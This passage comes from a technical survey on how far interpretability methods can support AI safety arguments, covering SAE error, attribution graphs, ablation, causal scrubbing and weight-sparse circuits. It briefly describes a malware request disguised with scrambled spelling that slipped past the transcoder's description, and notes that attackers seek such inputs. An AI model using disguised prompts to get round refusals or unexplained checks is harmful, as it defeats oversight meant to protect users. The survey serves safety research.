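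Simon's ε is a ceiling on the largest entry, and the 2.5 points do not give such a bound because they are an average over pairs of tasks. A bound would also have to account for the neurons outside the modules. Even if no two tasks shared a neuron, 46 sets of 0.1% would cover only 4.6% of the MLP neurons, so more than 95% of them belong to no module in this matrix.

### Cutting along directions instead of neurons

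Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied how much the choice of directions matters. They multiply the activation vector h by a matrix T and split the result into three blocks:

T·h = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first block should contain what function A needs and the second what function B needs. The third, the residual subspace, takes everything else. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity by what T may do:

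- **Unit modularity:** T only reorders the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** T may rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles. This is enough for the network with two neurons described above.
- **Linear modularity:** T may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. It can separate functions whose directions are not at right angles.

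Each level includes the one before it. In the experiments on recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained T together with simple readouts, so that block A alone contained enough information for task A, and block B enough for task B. They then tested the result by ablation. At every time step, they applied T, set one block to zero, transformed back and let the network continue.

The test looks for a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuropsychology. Damage to one part must impair the first function and spare the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. Let s₁ and s₂ be the losses of accuracy that the two ablations cause in their own functions, and c₁ and c₂ the losses they cause in the other function. The double dissociation index is

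DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

The index is the weaker of the two intended effects minus the stronger of the two side effects. In the example with two neurons, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 when the modules are neurons and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when they are directions.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus nonlinearity, these two tasks separated at every level, with an index of 0.59 by units, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a general linear map. Networks with the tanh nonlinearity, which levels off for large inputs, had an index of 0.00 by units. A learned reordering of the units raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. Earlier researchers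 had examined the units of such tanh networks and concluded that the networks lacked modular structure.

In a second experiment, a network saw noisy motion and colour at once and had to report whichever a context signal indicated. Units and rotations gave an index near zero here, so only a general linear map worked. These are the average accuracies over ten networks, in percent:

| Ablated part | Motion | Colour |
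|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual subspace | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The table is a small coupling matrix. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, the side effects are at most 3.6 points, and the index is about 0.28. Ablating the residual lowers performance on each task by about 15 points, roughly four times the larger side effect. The two named modules are therefore nearly independent of each other, but both tasks also depend on the residual, which nobody has described. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual holds shared or redundant information and leave open how it is organised.

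Their results for vision and language models rest on weaker evidence. They trained T on examples that match in only one respect, such as the same scene in different artistic styles, or sentences with the same grammar and different meanings. They then looked up an item's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many matched it in the intended respect. In Swin-Base, an image model, searching the style subspace found 16 times as many style matches as searching the content subspace with a general linear map, but only 1.1 times as many with units. In Pythia-410M, a language model, they scored how selectively the subspaces retrieve matching grammar, with a maximum score of 1. The score was 0.33 with units, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general linear map.

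Retrieval shows that a subspace contains certain information, but not that the network uses the subspace. In the motion and colour experiment, Saha and colleagues found single directions that accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the two signals, yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a point. They name behavioural tests as the natural next step for the vision and language models. Until someone runs them, no ablation result supports the claim that grammar and meaning are separate modules in a language model.

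### A contract for a valid decomposition

Modules should have low coupling and, when put back together, still behave like the original network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, combine these requirements for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. They pay special attention to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the class. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on ordinary test data and still differ at this boundary.

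Suppose K components together replace the original classifier, and component k uses the set Sₖ of the original's units, S. The decomposition meets the contract with parameters ε, τ, γ and η if

Pr(the predicted classes differ, given an input within distance τ of the boundary) ≤ ε

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every two components

|Sₖ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every component

The first condition requires fidelity, but K copies of the whole network would satisfy it. The second condition therefore limits how many units two components share, and the third requires every component to be smaller than the original network. If the two classifiers disagree away from the boundary with probability at most δ, they disagree overall with probability at most ε + δ. The contract does not specify δ, so bounding it requires separate evidence.

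Lee and colleagues test the contract with a procedure called SAVED. It starts with one component per class, each computing the score of its own class and the highest score among the others. Next it generates inputs close to the boundary by changing an input until its class flips, then repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different classes. It then learns which neurons each component can do without, keeping the weights fixed. Finally, it assigns the class whose component has the highest score and checks the conditions. Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary exactly, so this check uses the 20% of test inputs on which the original network's two highest scores are closest.

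The thresholds were ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. BERT-small, a small language model, met the contract on DBPedia-14, where it sorts texts into 14 categories. Its components disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the inputs near the boundary, or at most 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error. Every component dropped half of its neurons, and the largest overlap was 0.36. Other ways of removing parts did worse on at least one condition:

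| Method on DBPedia-14 | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| SAVED, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 |
| Mutual-information pruning | 34.9% | 0.87 |

Wanda is a standard method for shrinking networks. When it removed single weights, its 14 components reproduced the original network almost perfectly, but they were nearly identical to each other.

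The same language model failed on AG News, which has four news categories. Disagreement was 21.3% overall and about equally bad in every class, ranging from 18% to 31%. Lee and colleagues suggest that with fewer classes each component has to cover a broader range of meanings, though they note that the two data sets also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, both a convolutional network (ResNet-34) and a vision transformer (DeiT-small) failed in every configuration. Removing whole units separated the components but changed too many predictions, while removing single weights could preserve the predictions but left the components overlapping almost entirely.

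Lee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between language transformers, which encode classes in separable parts, and vision models, which spread them over shared features. The evidence for such a general difference is weak, since one language task passed and another failed. All the cuts were also made along neurons, channels or single weights. Saha and colleagues found no separation along units in tanh networks that did separate after a rotation, and the same might be true of the vision models.

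The structural part of the contract is also easy to meet. Two random halves of a network share half of their neurons, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 is 0.36, which means that two components, each half the size of the network, share about 53% of their neurons. A pass shows that half of the neurons are enough for each class and that these halves are not all the same, but not that the components are separate in the way Simon's rooms are.

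### How modules can look more separate than they are

A researcher who keeps searching for directions until two functions separate may be overfitting. A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. A linear map can turn any two non-parallel directions into separate axes, so finding such axes is weak evidence that the functions are separate in the network. Stretching directions unevenly also distorts sizes. In some of the vision experiments by Saha and colleagues, T stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so a tiny error in the new coordinates could be large in the original ones.

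Saha and colleagues controlled for this problem in the networks for motion and colour. They compared the learned maps with random maps that stretched the space equally unevenly, and with maps trained on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.01 for those trained on shuffled answers. Flexible maps also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share their core computation, where the index never exceeded 0.052. Flexibility alone therefore did not produce the separation in these networks. A safety argument that uses fitted directions needs similar controls for its own network, and the coupling should be measured on data not used for the fitting.

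Even a fair measurement of coupling holds only for the kind of inputs used to make it. Han and colleagues used short questions that mostly require a single skill, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They say that following the end of a detective novel requires deduction, knowledge of people and knowledge of physics to work together. Their matrix does not measure coupling on such text, where it could be much stronger. Averages can also hide rare cases. If ablating one module ruins another function on one input in a thousand, the average loss is only 0.1 percentage points, so the matrix entry looks negligible even though the function depends completely on that module for that input.

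Finally, a result about two functions leaves the others untested. Saha and colleagues evaluated three of the 55 pairs formed by their 11 tasks. Ablating the subspace for one task could spare its partner but destroy performance on the other nine, and the index would still be high. Different pairs may also require a different T, so the separations may not combine into a single division of the network. Han and colleagues come closer to a full matrix, with 2,070 combinations of ablated and tested task, but none of their 46 tasks is a harmful action. A safety argument needs a column for the forbidden action, and filling it in requires inputs on which the network might take that action.

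## Measuring the computation that named features leave out

The coupling matrices in the previous section cover only parts that researchers have already identified. When those parts are SAE features, they leave out the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, where x is an activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Researchers measure this error by its size in the activations or by how much the network's output degrades when x̂ replaces x.

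### Two measures that can disagree

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with how much the activations vary:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation, and the averages run over many tokens. FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a copy that always equals the mean.

The other measure is the added loss, which is how much a language model's loss rises when researchers run it on the same texts with x̂ in place of x at one layer. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.2, the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 18%. A common variant reports how much of the loss the SAE recovers compared with setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE and 10 with the activations set to zero. The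 SAE then recovers 97.5% of the difference between 10 and 2.0, but the percentage is high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much.

FVU weights each direction by its variance, while the added loss depends on how later layers use that direction. Suppose activations vary along only two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of 1% but removes all the information those layers use. An SAE that misses the first and reconstructs the second perfectly has an FVU of 99%, and the network works as before.

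Real language models come close to this example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten of them with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component or PC1. SAEs copy this direction almost perfectly, so if w is its share of the variance, then

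FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, which is about 890 times the ordinary FVU. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would still have explained about 99.9% of the total variance. The network uses PC1 to steer attention towards certain tokens, but reproducing it well is weak evidence that an SAE has captured anything else.

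Some published dictionaries have the same problem. The typical ratio between the two versions of FVU is 98.8 for Qwen Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. Much of the difference comes from preprocessing. Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan dropped the roughly 0.8% of activations with the most extreme lengths, as the dictionary's makers had done in training. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers and how the researchers scaled the activations.

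One remedy is to subtract PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and then add PC1 back. With 64 active features per token, standard SAEs left 12 to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The remedy lowered this unexplained variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models, so most of it has some other cause.

Massive activations also distort which features look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. Several features together reconstruct PC1, and their components in other directions cancel. Ablating one breaks the cancellation and raises the loss, so part of the damage comes from how the SAE reconstructs PC1 rather than from what the feature does in the network. Even after Delisle and Tan separated PC1, only 44 to 68% of all features recurred from one training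 run to another, so which computation counts as described depends partly on chance.

### What the error consists of

A large error may mean that the dictionary is too small to include rarer features, or that the activations contain something no sparse list of features can capture. A larger dictionary would help only in the first case. Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tried to distinguish these cases in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took about 247,000 activations from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix b to predict the error e from the activation x as b·x. They used 150,000 activations for the fit and tested the prediction on the rest.

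The fitted matrix predicted about half of the error vector, though the share varied from 15 to 72% between SAEs. A second linear fit predicted the squared length of the error better, explaining 70 to 95% of its variation across all the SAEs and over 90% in many cases. The error is not predictable simply because SAE copies are about 10% shorter than the originals. If that were the reason, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, giving a cosine similarity of 1, but the similarity was only about 0.5.

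The part of the error that b·x predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of increasing size for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features per token. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. For the total, they fitted a curve of the form

FVU(m) ≈ a·m^(−α) + c

where m is the number of features in the dictionary, and a, α and c are positive constants. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so they attribute it to absent features, meaning features that a larger SAE would learn. The constant c does not shrink, and it lies above the level of the nonlinear error. To take invented numbers, suppose that FVU is 30%, c is 20% and the nonlinear error is 14%. Then 10 points come from absent features, 6 from linear error that persists at any size, and 14 from nonlinear error.

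If the trend continues, no dictionary with that many active features will have an error below c, however large the dictionary is. Training a bigger SAE of the same kind would therefore not be enough for a safety argument that requires a smaller error. Allowing more features to be active at once does reduce the nonlinear error, but it makes the description harder to read. The evidence for a fixed floor is strongest in the middle layers. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though the data there are sparse.

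Some of the error may not correspond to anything in the network. Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part comes mostly from the SAE, which gets the strengths and directions of its features slightly wrong. They tested this on artificial activations with known amounts of noise. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up mainly as nonlinear error, and noise added to the activations showed up mainly as linear error that larger dictionaries do not remove. If they are right, FVU overstates how much of the network's computation remains undescribed. But it doesn't overstate the problem for someone who wants to run the description in place of the network, because both kinds of error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

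The nonlinear error has also proved hard to reduce. A better method for choosing feature strengths lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The features learned from the nonlinear error were also somewhat harder to interpret. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error is concentrated on certain inputs.

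Two errors of equal length can raise a network's loss by different amounts. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors in a language model raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length, and he called them pathological. His result suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the network needs. Stefan Heimersheim, working first with Jake Mendel and then with Daniel Lee, repeated the comparison using random errors that pointed along the difference between two real activations, and found that the SAE errors no longer raised the loss more.

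The SAE errors therefore only looked unusually harmful in the first comparison, probably because the random errors they were compared with were unusually harmless. A random vector points mostly in directions that real activations hardly use. Estimating the amplification factor g from the second section by adding random noise to the activations may therefore give a value that is too low for the errors an SAE actually makes.

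### Error nodes and the scores built on them

An SAE describes activations, but tracing a circuit also requires a description of how one set of features produces the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders for this. A feature of such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The prediction for layer l is

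ŷ(l) = sum over all layers k ≤ l of W(k→l)·a(k)

where a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k and W(k→l) is a matrix of learned weights. Since ŷ(l) approximates what the MLP computes, the transcoder can take the MLP's place.

Replacing every MLP at once makes the errors compound. When the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases.

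To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the error, y(l) − ŷ(l), at each layer and token position and add it back as a fixed vector. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. The patched model then reproduces the network's output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, and its features interact linearly. An attribution graph shows these interactions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing the computation backwards has to stop at them.

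The patched model matches the network exactly only as long as nothing changes. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in the two, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the definitions. Let A(v,u) be the direct effect of node u on node v. Dividing its absolute value by the total for all nodes that feed into v gives u's share of v's input:

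share(v,u) = |A(v,u)| / (sum over all u′ of |A(v,u′)|)

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of a node on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. Every path starts at a token or an error node, so the influences of these starting points add up to 1. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

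Suppose a token feeds one feature, that feature feeds a second, and the second feeds the output. Each feature and the output get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. With six steps instead of three, the completeness score would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would fall to about 0.26. The replacement score is stricter because an error anywhere along a path lowers it.

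Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer, whose features write only to that layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Separate transcoders usually produce longer paths because they need a chain of features to carry information that one cross-layer feature can deliver directly. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

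These scores are for complete graphs, which are too large for anyone to read. Researchers prune a graph before interpreting it, and the part they remove counts as ignored coupling because the features they drop are known. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. The description a person reads therefore has a larger remainder than the full graph's scores suggest.

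### How much current dictionaries leave out

Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. The four differ in how they decide which features may be active. Cross-Layer TopK, the method they propose, keeps the 360 strongest features for each token, wherever in the network they are, while Per-Layer TopK keeps ten in every layer. The scores are averages over 100 prompts:

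| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Even with the best of these, more than a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs is unexplained, and about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Layers also differ widely, which the averages don't show. With Per-Layer TopK, FVU is about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19, where Cross-Layer TopK lowers it by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues excluded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text, from these measurements.

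Results for other models are of the same order. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training such transcoders, reports an FVU of roughly 20 to 30% on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both much smaller than Qwen3-8B. Replacement scores were about 0.8 and completeness scores about 0.95. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reached an average reconstruction error of 11.5% on their 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for which they used 30 million features.

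Larger dictionaries reduce FVU, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU fell in proportion to m^(−0.16), so each doubling of the number of features lowered it by about 11%. At that rate, halving FVU takes about 76 times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range of sizes. A floor like the one Engels and colleagues found for SAEs would slow further progress even more.

The dictionaries also rank differently depending on the measure. JumpReLU has the worst FVU in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths to take. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint study by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a sharper conflict when they retrained transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model, with the transcoders in place, would predict the same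 next tokens as the original. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but FVU hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23) and the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Improving the output thus did not make the attribution graphs more complete, and optimising one of these measures won't necessarily improve the others.

A high replacement score is not evidence that anyone understands the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from ordinary neurons instead of learned features. With all the neurons included, the graph has no error nodes, so the score is a perfect 1.0. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the graph has many nodes that nobody can name correctly. When only 10 to 100 units may be active, Gemma Scope transcoders score higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders do not.

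Learned features can also have wrong names, and a wrong name doesn't change FVU, the added loss or either graph score. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of inputs exists for a feature related to refusing harmful requests.

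A safety argument depends heavily on which inputs produce the errors. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not identify what triggered the refusal. They consider this unsurprising, because the prompt was unlike typical text and the transcoder was likely to predict it poorly. Attackers look for such prompts, so an average over ordinary text gives little information about the remainder under attack. Averages are also a poor guide to rare behaviour, which the section on statistical certificates discusses.

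One also cannot convert the scores into the bound B from the first section. The scores add up absolute values, so two errors that push the output in opposite directions both count in full even if they cancel. They also describe shares of influence on one output for one prompt. Certificates that start from the SAE error must explicitly account for how the error affects the output.

### What frozen attention leaves out

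Attribution graphs have a second omission, which the error nodes do not capture. An attention head computes its output at position i as

output(i) = sum over positions j of α(i,j)·V·h(j)

where h(j) is the vector at position j and V is a fixed matrix. The weights α(i,j) are the attention pattern. They determine how much the head copies from each position, and the network computes them from the contents of positions i and j. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold them fixed, their graphs show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the head moved it.

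Sometimes an attribution graph leaves out the computation we want to explain. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" through a well-known mechanism in which an attention head finds an earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that "Sally" in the text promotes "Sally" in the output. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this kind of omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

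The scores do not measure any of this. A graph could have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1 and still omit the step that decided the answer. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts whose next token had already appeared in the text, which removes cases like Aunt Sally. Their scores therefore come from prompts on which frozen attention is less likely to matter. Lindsey and colleagues mention a later extension of the method that accounts for attention, but groups other than its developers had not yet reproduced it on open models.

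The missing part is both undescribed computation and coupling, in the terms of the first section. One module can completely change the output by changing which positions a head in another module attends to, without adding anything to the vectors that the head copies. A measurement that holds the attention patterns fixed records this influence as zero.

### Must a simpler description be wrong somewhere?

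Every description that people can understand is simpler than the network, so it might seem that every such description must leave a remainder. Rao (2025) makes this precise in *The Limits of AI Explainability* using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Let f be the network and g the description, both treated as functions from inputs to outputs. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and K(g) would equal K(f). So if K(g) is smaller than K(f), g and f must differ on at least one input.

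The argument is correct, but it doesn't imply that a network with billions of weights has a high K(f). A program far shorter than the list of weights might compute exactly the same function, and nobody can check this in general, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity.

The theorem also gives no useful information about the size of the difference. A description satisfies it whether it is wrong everywhere or wrong on one input in a trillion by a millionth of a percentage point. Rao distinguishes the expected error, an average over likely inputs, from the worst-case error over all inputs. A description can have a tiny expected error and still have a large worst-case error.

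Rao goes further for Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. For the hardest of these functions, the complexity of an explanation with a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For example, dividing each dimension into ten steps gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, and a sufficiently irregular function may need a separate value in each cell. Other Lipschitz functions are much simpler, such as a constant function, which a single number describes. Whether a trained network is among the hardest is an empirical question.

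Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof that some error must exist does not establish this by itself, because the error could be negligible. A safety argument also does not require a perfect copy of the network. It covers a limited set of inputs, and under Rao's own results, an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole function.

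## Testing the remainder by removing or replacing it

The scores in the previous section measure the remainder's size, but a safety argument depends on how much the remainder affects the network's output. To test this, researchers remove the remainder or replace it with something uninformative, then run the network again. If the output doesn't change, how much they can conclude depends on what they put in the remainder's place.

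The output on an input x is f(c(x), R(x)), where c(x) is what the described parts contribute and R(x) is the remainder. Ablating the remainder replaces R(x) with another value R′, so the output becomes f(c(x), R′).

Suppose R is a single number that is 5 on one input in fifty and 0 on all others. Whenever R exceeds 3, later layers add R − 3 to the score of a forbidden action. A researcher tests the network on twenty inputs, and R is 0 on all of them. Setting R to zero or multiplying it by a random factor has no effect, because R is already 0. Setting R to its average, 0.1, also has no effect. Replacing R with its value from another input chosen at random raises the score by 2 in one draw out of fifty. Only a test that covers every value from 0 to 5 is certain to find the increase.

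| Test | Replacement for the remainder | What an unchanged output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The described parts are enough on the tested inputs |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a data set | The same, while keeping any constant contribution of the remainder |
| Resampling | Its value on another random input | The behaviour rarely needs what the remainder encodes about the input |
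| Random partial removal | Each component multiplied by its own random factor | Components of the remainder rarely hide effects by cancelling each other |
| Adversarial partial removal | The most damaging factors a search can find | The search found no combination that matters |
| Verification | Every value over a continuous range of inputs | No value in that range changes the output by more than a stated amount |

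The table is ordered only roughly from weak to strong. In the example, resampling detects an effect that random partial removal misses.

On the inputs tested, even zero ablation gives the exact difference between the network and a description that sets the remainder to zero. Conclusions about other inputs require the stronger tests, since the remainder may take values there that it did not take in the test.

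Zero is also an arbitrary choice. A component whose output is always close to 10 gives later layers no information about the input, but setting it to zero can still badly damage the network's performance if those layers rely on the constant. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the mean may be a value that never occurs, such as 0 when the output is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which by definition does no more damage than zero or the mean. This method yields smaller circuits with lower loss. The lowest-loss constant is unsuitable for a bound, because the remainder may take more damaging values in use. Pessimal ablation, which the section on worst-case proofs explains, uses the most damaging value instead.

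### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued for resampling, which replaces a module's output with its output on a random other input. Researchers who say that a module doesn't matter usually mean that its output encodes nothing about the input that the behaviour needs. Resampling tests this claim because the replacement has all the usual properties of the module's output but no connection with the correct answer. Replacing the output with huge numbers would wreck almost any network, but it would test whether the network ignores the output altogether, which researchers rarely mean.

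Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to the parts that a description covers. Suppose each input is a list of three numbers. According to the description, module A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, module B does the same for the second, and module D combines the two results. Module C and the third number are irrelevant under this description. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenters can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. They can take C's activation from any input. Working back from the output, they make all the permitted replacements in the same run. If the description is right, performance should not change.

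Redwood Research tested a description of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The description named three attention heads and what each computes. Its score was the percentage of the model's performance it recovered, where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled answers. It scored 88% when it also specified how two of the heads obtain their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head, and 72% when it did so for all three. A second test covered induction, the mechanism that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" in the previous section's example. In a two-layer model, a simple account of induction recovered only 35% of the performance, and a revised account recovered 86%.

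These percentages are averages over random draws, so they don't bound the remainder. A false description can also score well. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data set. Some replacements improve performance, which masks the damage from others. For example, a model may have a rule of thumb and other modules that suppress it where it does not apply. Scrubbing those modules improves performance on inputs where the rule works. Redwood Research also draws all the unimportant inputs to a module from the same random example, so two components that always cancel still cancel after scrubbing. Redwood proposes a further test in which an adversary makes the description more specific wherever this changes the result most.

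Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its negative results led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. Shlegeris thought that few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that they look bad because they are unimpressive. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

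### Transformers with few connections

One response to poor explanations is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, over the first half of training in most runs. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are far fewer couplings to describe.

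"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct choice, with all nodes outside the circuit fixed at their average activation over the training data. The circuits in the weight-sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense transformers with the same training loss.

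The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test. They ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, and performance on the tasks fell severely.

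Their best evidence is a prediction about the complete model, with nothing ablated. The circuit that decides how many closing brackets a list needs averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The prediction was about inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit, and a safety argument requires this kind of generalisation.

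Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires activations with the same meaning under the description to be interchangeable, which held for only some tasks. It also requires that replacing the values of irrelevant nodes with values from any other input does not harm performance. In early experiments, this second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues still consider the loss of rigour modest, because they expect unusual activations to harm performance far more often than they help it.

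*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives reason to doubt this defence. Drori replicated the main results on short English stories, then applied the same search to a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training did not reward this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. A search that can choose among thousands of nodes will pick the cases where an unusual activation helps, even if such activations usually do harm.

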